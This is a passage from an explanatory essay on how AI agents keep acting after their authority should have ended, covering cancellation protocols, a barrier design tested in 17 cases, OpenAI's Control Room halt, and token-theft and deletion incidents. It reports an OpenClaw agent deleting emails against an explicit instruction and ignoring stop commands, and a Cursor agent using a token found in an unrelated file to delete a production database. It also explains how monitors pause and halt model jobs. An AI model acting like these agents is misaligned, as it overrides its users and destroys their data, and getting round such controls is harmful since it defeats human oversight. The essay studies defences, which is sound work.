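The reply, the revocation and the check in step 3 were all genuine. The task was cancelled, but only after the queue had accepted the message. Revoking the token did not help because the hotel had checked it when the agent made the reservation and did not check it again at confirmation. Shutting down the agent's program made no difference because it had nothing left to do.

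Zhu and Wang point out that two common standards for agents, the Model Context Protocol and A2A, which is used to pass tasks between agents, treat cancellation as only a request. This is reasonable because a remote service may already have done something it can't reverse. But a successful reply to a cancellation request doesn't prove that nothing more will happen.

Shutting down the booking program would stop the cancelled reservation from going through, but it would also stop bookings for every other department. If the program keeps running for those departments, it could complete the cancelled booking along with theirs.

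### A barrier at each service

Zhu and Wang would solve this by tying each piece of work to the grant that authorised it and having every service refuse work under a grant that has ended. To begin the shutdown, the issuer marks the manager's grant as retired and stops creating new permissions from it. This step alone would not stop the hotel from accepting a confirmation that the old grant had already authorised.

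Each service that could carry out the work therefore records a barrier in its own log, and after that entry it accepts no requests under the old grant. In the example, the hotel's barrier matters most. When the booking program tries to confirm the room, the hotel's system checks which grant the request depends on and rejects it.

Requests will sometimes arrive while news of the shutdown is still spreading. Suppose *k* is an action that service *p* accepted under the old grant, and *b*ₚ is the barrier at that service. For the shutdown to be complete, every such action has to satisfy

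*k* ≺ₚ *b*ₚ

where ≺ₚ means "comes earlier in the log of service *p*". An action accepted before the barrier stands, and the service has to issue a receipt for it. Each service thus has its own cut-off, much as the Treaty of Ghent set different deadlines for different seas, although the treaty's deadlines passed whether or not the news had arrived. A service that never hears of the shutdown installs no barrier and may go on accepting the old work.

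Checking each service separately is not enough either, because a message may still be on its way between them. One service could correctly report that it had no work left just after sending a message, and another could correctly report the same just before receiving it. Zhu and Wang give every message between services a unique number, and the shutdown is complete only when the system can account for each message as accepted, refused or expired.

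The system then returns one of three results: the old grant can no longer cause any new action, some work under it is still live, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A day of silence from a service doesn't show that it has stopped, so waiting alone is not enough to change the third result to the first.

### Work that somebody else also authorised

Some jobs rest on more than one grant. Suppose the manager and the head of sales both want a room for the same conference, and call their grants A and B. Zhu and Wang record the smallest sets of grants that would be enough to authorise the job:

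- {{A}, {B}} means that either person's grant is enough.
- {{A, B}} means that the job needs both.

If the manager withdraws A, the booking can continue in the first case but has to stop in the second. To continue a booking that was running under A, the system has to check that B is still valid, authorise the booking again under B and leave the remaining work unchanged. Otherwise a program could escape any revocation by pointing to another grant it held.

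Letting the other work continue is partly a matter of fairness to the head of sales, who has not cancelled anything. It also makes revocation more practical. If ending one person's grant regularly broke other people's work, administrators would be slow to revoke grants, and old permissions would stay open longer.

### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang built a small version of this system and ran it through 17 cases. The most useful cases compare what happens to the same late action under different kinds of shutdown. A separate worker program started a job, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to complete the action anyway.

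| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the grant and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused |

The action was already scheduled in all five cases, so the barrier accounts for the difference. In two more cases, the barrier held after a system restart and against a program that had loaded its information before the shutdown. In another case, a job was moved to a second valid grant and allowed to finish. When evidence from a service was missing, the system correctly did not report that the work had stopped.

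All 17 cases produced the results Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program confirmed those results and rejected 44 records that the pair had altered to hide a violation. This is good evidence that the program being tested follows its design.

The test is much weaker evidence that the design would work in a real company. The "services" were parts of a local test program and the actions were harmless records, so no hotel, bank or mail provider took part. Zhu and Wang compared the design with cancellation by running both, but they argued only from definitions that revoking a token or ending a process would be insufficient. That argument is sound for the booking example, but it doesn't show how often real services leave work in this state.

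The guarantee also depends on having a complete list of the services the work could reach, and on each of them being able to enforce a barrier. If a service offers no barrier, no expiry and no reliable way to check what is still pending, an outsider can't tell whether it has finished. Many users would then see "not enough evidence", which is more accurate than "cancelled" but doesn't help them much. The system also doesn't undo anything. If the hotel accepted the confirmation a moment before its barrier, the manager would still have to ask for a refund.

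### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 an AI agent kept deleting its user's email while she was telling it to stop. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). It began deleting messages anyway.

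Yue sent commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. In a post on X on 23 February, she described running to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she later told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

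Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when an agent shortens its record of a long conversation to make room for more. She had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. If her explanation is right, that test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox would not have filled the agent's memory. Her explanation is plausible, but she based it on what she could see as a user.

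Yue's condition existed only as text in the conversation, while the agent had permission to delete emails. The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. With that access alone, it could not have deleted anything even if it had forgotten her condition. Yue would have had to grant more access after approving the suggestions, a small inconvenience compared with losing the emails.

It isn't clear why the commands from her phone failed. A chat message is a weak way to stop an agent anyway, because the model has to read it and then act on it. Killing the processes didn't depend on the model. It worked here, presumably because the agent was sending each deletion from the Mac mini and had not left a list of them with another service. In the booking example, killing the processes would have come too late.

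Yue's agent exceeded her instructions while the job was still open, so it was not using residual authority. The two cancellation reports that Khan found are closer to that, since in both the work continued after a stop. But they are bug reports about frameworks, and Khan describes no harm from them. Neither they nor Yue's account clearly shows a deployed agent that kept acting for a closed task under its own permissions.

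### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Yue had to reach only one machine, but a company that trains large models has jobs spread across many and needs a way to stop any of them from one place. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built such a system, called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

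凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models that OpenAI is training. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because these permission checks use a cache, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

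This is a much stronger control than a message asking an agent to stop, because an agent can't choose its next step without model output and the refusal doesn't depend on its cooperation. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs connected to it get no output until it is working again. Services that check only a token's signature and expiry time instead allow access by default until the token expires.

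The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system decides to intervene. According to TechSpot, OpenAI set itself a target in August of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the activity. If an agent took one action per second, it could take about 35 more actions during the halt, but 3,600 during the hour that those targets allow. Monitors that pause jobs directly should be faster in serious cases, if they detect the problem.

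Stopping the model's output also doesn't stop everything the model has started. A script that is already copying files can finish without the model, and a message waiting in another company's queue can still go out. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company contains models in sandboxes during research, which should limit what such a script can reach. That protection comes from the sandbox, and the 35-second figure doesn't measure how well the sandbox works.

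Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, not the models that customers use. 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for emergencies and for taking a model offline. A business whose agent runs on an OpenAI model therefore can't count on the 35-second limit. Even if the model were cut off, the agent's access token for the business's mailbox would remain valid.

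## Access tokens left behind: Context.ai and PocketOS in 2026

An access token usually works for anyone who has a copy of it, so someone can do damage with it even after the agent it was meant for has stopped running. In early 2026 an intruder took a token from Context.ai, a company that makes AI agents, and used it to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for software developers. On 24 April a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, found a token meant for managing web addresses and used it to delete the company's main database.

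### How an intruder reached Vercel

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets from a user's own files and messages. The suite's Product Hunt launch page, *Context*, lists Gmail, Slack, Notion and Google Drive among more than forty tools it could connect to. An agent that works while its user is away needs lasting access, and Context.ai kept the tokens that gave this access on its own servers. Arcade (2026), which sells a competing way to store tokens, points out that one break-in at a company that holds tokens this way can expose many users' accounts.

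On 19 April 2026, Context.ai disclosed in its *Security Incident Response Statement* that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Neither company's statement gives the date when the employee signed up or last used the product.

In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in servers it rented from Amazon. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut down the servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. The intruder had apparently used one token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents.

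The security firm Hudson Rock traced the break-in to malware on the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been looking for Roblox cheats. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February. Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware, and Push Security (2026) calls Hudson Rock's explanation believable but unverified.

Vercel (2026) describes the next steps in a bulletin also first published on 19 April. The intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. These are settings that an app reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for databases, payment services and AI models. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading it back, and Vercel found no evidence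 that the intruder had read any of those. The intruder read unmarked variables belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

As far as the public accounts show, no AI agent took part in the break-in. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI to work faster, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. He based this on their speed and knowledge of Vercel, which is fairly weak evidence.

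### Had Context.ai already discontinued the product?

Several accounts, including Push Security's, call the AI Office Suite "deprecated", meaning Context.ai had withdrawn it or was about to. If Context.ai had withdrawn the product before the break-in, the company no longer had a reason to keep its users' tokens, and the tokens the intruder stole were residual authority.

Context.ai gives a different order of events. It says that the theft came first, and that it closed the servers after finding the intruder, "to fully deprecate the consumer product". By this account, the intruder took the tokens from a system that was still running. The word "fully" could mean that Context.ai had already begun to withdraw the product, but neither its statement nor Push Security gives an earlier date.

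The simplest explanation is that writers in late April described the product as it was by then. Arcade's phrase "now-deprecated" fits this. But the evidence doesn't rule out an earlier, partial withdrawal.

Turning off Context.ai's servers would not in itself have cancelled the token that opened Vercel's Workspace, because Google had issued it. Context.ai doesn't mention revoking any tokens in March, and Push Security says that neither company had revoked the access. Arcade reports that Context.ai also took down the application's registration with Google, but gives no date.

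Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dates the intruder's first use of the token to March, without giving a day, and the activity inside Vercel to March and April. These dates need some caution because Trend Micro first wrote that the compromise began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months, then corrected this on 21 April to about two months.

This was a clear case of residual authority if the intruder first used the token after Context.ai closed the product it served. If the intruder used it before then, the token was an ordinary permission that somebody had stolen. Neither company has published the date that would settle this.

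### What would have kept the intruder out of Vercel

The surest protection would have been to stop the employee from creating the token. Push Security notes that Google Workspace can require an administrator's approval before employees connect new apps. CyberScoop reports that Vercel and Context.ai each partly blamed the other. Both were partly right, because Vercel's settings let an employee give an outside company broad access to a work account, and Context.ai then lost control of the token.

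A narrower scope would probably have helped a lot. A tool that makes presentations could do much of its work with access to a few chosen files, which would have been much less useful to an intruder than the whole account. Excluding email would have been especially helpful, because mailboxes often contain password reset links. But Vercel hasn't explained exactly how the intruder got from the Google account into the employee's Vercel account, so it isn't clear which permissions the attack required.

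Whether expiry would have worked depends on how often the employee used the product. Push Security thinks the employee probably tried it once and forgot about it. In that case, a rule that ended access after thirty days without use might well have removed the token before the intruder found it. If the employee was still making slides with it every week, the same rule would have left the token in place.

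Revoking all the tokens in March would have cut off the intruder's access through Context.ai. But if the intruder was already inside Vercel, they could still have used any other passwords or keys they had found there. Changing the employee's Google password would not have been enough, because this kind of token keeps working after a password change, as Trend Micro explains.

Revocation also has to cover every grant. Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store on 27 March, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension had a separate permission to read files in Google Drive. A user who cancelled only the Office Suite's access could have left the extension's permission in place.

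Vercel's customers had a similar problem with the keys they had stored there. Vercel warned them to replace those keys before deleting their projects or accounts, because stolen keys could still open other companies' services after the deletion. One customer said that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the break-in, OpenAI had warned him that a key he kept only in Vercel had leaked. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report.

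Customers of Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS used, suffered a similar theft that October. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, say that an intruder decrypted some of the variables customers had stored there. The theft affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. He says he was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April.

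Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

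The agent then sent Railway a single request. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production database that PocketOS's customers were using and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

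When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This statement made headlines, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it did not literally cover a request to Railway. A careful developer would still have understood that the same caution applied.

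Crane sensibly concluded from this that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production system, and Crane says these failed too.

### Railway's response

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's side within days, saying that Railway had recovered the database and PocketOS had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane confirms this. Earlier reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe PocketOS as still working from the old backup.

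Crane had believed the newer backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. But for more than thirty hours, Railway had been unable to tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

The two accounts also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed:

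- An account token covers everything in all of a user's workspaces.
- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one project, or one environment within it, such as staging.
- Apps from other companies can connect through OAuth, with specific permissions that the user has approved.

Crane had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the differences between the kinds clear, and that the easiest way to create one gave users more access than they needed.

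I still find Crane's complaint partly justified. Workspace and project tokens limit where somebody can act, but not what they can do there. A token for the staging environment should have kept the agent away from production. But a token for managing a live service's addresses would presumably have to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the database. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses. Of the four kinds, only OAuth seems to offer limits like that, and Railway designed it for other companies' apps.

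### Whether an end date would have saved the database

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says when Crane created the token, or whether he was still using it to manage web addresses. If he had finished with it, an expiry date or prompt revocation would have made it useless to the agent. If he still needed it, the token had a legitimate purpose on the day of the deletion, and its main fault was its excessive scope. PocketOS is therefore a clearer example of excessive scope than of residual authority.

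Nobody had given the agent this token, so limiting the agent's permission to one stated task, as some designs for coding agents do, would not have helped if the agent could still read the file that contained the token and contact Railway directly. Someone would have had to revoke the token, move it out of the agent's reach or block its connection to Railway.

At Vercel, an outsider used a token for a purpose its owner never intended. The PocketOS agent did the same while trying to finish a different job for the token's owner.

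Railway's main remedy was to wait 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by software. Its website already did this so that users could change their minds. The delay doesn't depend on the token, and it is a good safeguard against mistakes by an agent or a person. It would not have helped Vercel's customers, because a delay on deletion doesn't stop an intruder from copying a key.

Railway had reason to make this change earlier, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletions requested by software were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. The employee also quoted the company's documentation, which warned of this. Yet when Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper,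 replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have saved his database, since he never meant to delete it. But some companies delete storage automatically many times a day, and they would need an exemption or would soon approve the messages without reading them.

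### How long unneeded credentials stay valid

It is hard to measure how long credentials outlast their purpose, because the service that issues a token normally records when it was last valid but not when its owner stopped needing it. Security companies mostly publish figures on other things. Push Security, for example, found an average of 17 AI apps connected to each organisation's Google or Microsoft accounts, and thinks that most organisations have approved one or two at most. This suggests that administrators are unaware of many of the connections, but employees may still be using them.

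Kolhe (2026) says in *AI Security* that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived credentials, but gives no source. Kolhe works at Okta on products for managing agents' access, and Okta benefits if customers worry about this. The figure is plausible, but it doesn't show how long any credential remained valid.

Cases with known dates are more informative, although they become public only because something went wrong. One involves LiteLLM, a program that many developers use to connect their software to different AI models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how somebody put a master key in a public code repository in May. Attackers used the key to obtain three more tokens, and on 21 October, about five months after the leak, the company's release system published a compromised version of LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM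 Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that nobody had revoked the master key, and that the compromised version stole credentials from the people who installed it.

A chat product from NEAR AI is a better example than Context.ai of a discontinued product that remained open to attack. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in that November, in which an intruder reached a system behind the product, which the company had already deprecated. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and got into 18 agents still running on an older system, including their chat histories. NEAR AI doesn't say how long the chat product had been out of use. An expiry date on its users' permissions might not have protected them, because the intruder came in through a software flaw and took data the company had kept.

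Kolhe's main example is the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift chat agent connected to its customers' Salesforce and Google accounts. The thieves reached data from more than 700 organisations. The evidence shows only that some of the tokens were months old, which doesn't prove Kolhe's claim that they had outlived their purpose. Many of the customers may still have been using Drift, in which case they still needed the tokens. Even so, earlier expiry would have given the thieves less time to use them.

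### Short-lived tokens and automatic revocation

In a hypothetical example from Kolhe, an agent finishes its task on day 10, the employee who set it up leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45 with a token valid for 90 days. The table shows when the agent's access would have ended under four rules.

| What ends the access | Day it ends | How long it outlasts the task |
|---|---|---|
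| The token's 90-day expiry | 90 | 80 days |
| Revocation when the employee leaves | 30 | 20 days |
| One-hour tokens, renewed only while the task is open | 10 | Up to an hour |
| Revocation when the task ends | 10 | Almost no time, if the service checks for revoked tokens |

Any of the last three rules would have prevented the access on day 45. The last two, however, need a reliable record of when the task ended. A company usually knows when an employee leaves, but it may have no record of when an agent finished with a set of invoices. An office assistant like Context.ai's has no single task to finish, so a limit on how long it can go unused would suit it better.

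Short-lived tokens also need a rule for renewal. If the software can renew its access indefinitely, a thief who copies the longer-lived renewal token can also keep access past the one-hour limit. The issuer has to check at each renewal that the task is still open, the employee still works there and the user still wants the app.

Some of the technical standards for revoking access are older than AI agents. In 2013, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, published a standard way for an app to tell a token's issuer that it no longer needs the token. A company closing a product could send this request for every user before it turns off the servers. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in, has a format for services to notify each other when someone's access ends. Both standards work only if companies choose to use them and somebody notices that the access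 should end.

Agents make this harder because they often work for days without their user. Kolhe quotes the OpenID Foundation as saying that agents need "asynchronous execution with durable delegated authority", which means permission that lasts while the user is away. Short-lived tokens can still meet this need, provided that cancelling the user's grant stops them from being renewed.

Shorter-lived tokens offer less protection against a hijacking that takes only minutes, like the planted payment request that Surapani and colleagues describe. Kolhe cites both the Salesloft theft and a 2025 study of agent hijacking from NIST, the US standards agency.

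A token's expiry date still takes effect if the company behind an app goes bankrupt and nobody is left to cancel the token, just as the end date on a commission would still apply after the government that issued it fell. However, a scheduled job may fail overnight because its token has expired. That risk seems acceptable for a token that can delete a database.

Railway now encourages customers to connect their agents through a server that issues short-lived tokens. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the user's computer. An agent connected this way can still misuse the tools it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that it can't "go rogue" because its set of tools is fixed. The new server also doesn't affect tokens that customers saved to their computers years ago. If a customer in Crane's position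 switched to it but left the old file in place, any agent on the machine could still find and use the token in that file.
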